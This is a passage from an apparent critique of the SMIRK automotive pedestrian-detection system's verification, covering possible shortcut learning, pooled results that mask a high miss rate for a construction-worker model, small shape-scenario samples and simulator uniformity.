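The parameter-log audit would have found this difference. A rule that classifies anything crossing at a right angle at 4 metres per second as a basic shape is right on all 100 shape scenarios and 96.8% of the 4,928 pedestrian scenarios, which gives a balanced accuracy of 98.4%. Plain accuracy would have hidden the leak, because the rule is right on 96.8% of scenarios overall, while classifying everything as a pedestrian is right on 98.0%.

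A network that processes one frame at a time cannot measure speed, but it can estimate distance. The shapes crossed the road at right angles, so each stayed at a fixed distance along it. They therefore appeared only at 10, 20, 30 metres and so on, while pedestrians also appeared in between. It is unknown whether the network used this difference. The shapes in the internal test and verification data followed the same 20 scenarios, so those tests could not have exposed such a shortcut.

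The network could also have learned a cruder shortcut, that any object is a pedestrian. Only 0.23% of the development images contained a shape, always a cylinder, and 1.75% contained no object, so this rule was right in 99.8% of them. Borg and colleagues found that adding the cylinders was essential for the network to distinguish pedestrians from basic shapes. In the internal test data, the network still marked cones and spheres within 80 metres as pedestrians in about 430 of some 4,100 images without a pedestrian. The anomaly detector then rejected all of these shapes.

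Splitting the data by object model was a strength of the design. The verification data contained a woman in business clothes, a child, a construction worker, a cube and a pyramid, none of which appeared in the training data. The developers also reported results by group, and these results show a problem with the anomaly detector.

| Pedestrian in the verification data | Missed by the pedestrian network alone | Missed after adding the anomaly detector |
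|---|---|---|
| Woman in business clothes | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Construction worker | 0.1% | 3.8% |
| Child | 6.1% | 6.4% |

Most of the missed children were more than 80 metres away, outside the range the requirements covered. The results for the construction worker are more worrying, because all the additional misses were within 50 metres. Going by the reported counts, the complete system missed him in about 9% of images at that range. The requirement allowed 7%, and SMIRK met it with 3.2% only because Borg and colleagues pooled all the pedestrians. They checked the requirements separately for children but not for the worker. The system may have missed him because his clothing looked too different from anything in the development data, but they did not test that explanation.

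The developers also tested the complete system in 25 scenarios with pedestrians and 13 with shapes, then repeated them with small random changes. The shape scenarios varied the speed of the object and the car, and SMIRK never braked for a shape. But even if the 13 original shape scenarios were a random sample, passing all of them would show only that the failure rate is below about 21%, at 95% confidence. The verification data contains 208,884 images, but neighbouring frames are nearly identical because the simulator recorded ten per second, and only 40 of the underlying scenarios involved a shape.

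Every test ran in the same simulator, on a rural road in clear daylight, with almost no variation in scenery except moving clouds. This gave the network no way to link the weather or landscape to the label, but the tests could not show how it would perform anywhere else. Borg and colleagues acknowledge that the negative examples lacked variety, since nothing appears in a simulated scene unless someone adds it. They leave open how to specify requirements for such examples.

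All the pedestrians also had the same simulated radar signature, and all the shapes shared a different one. The pedestrian network used only camera images, so it could not have learned this difference. A network also trained on the radar signals could have told the two classes apart perfectly without learning what a pedestrian looks like.
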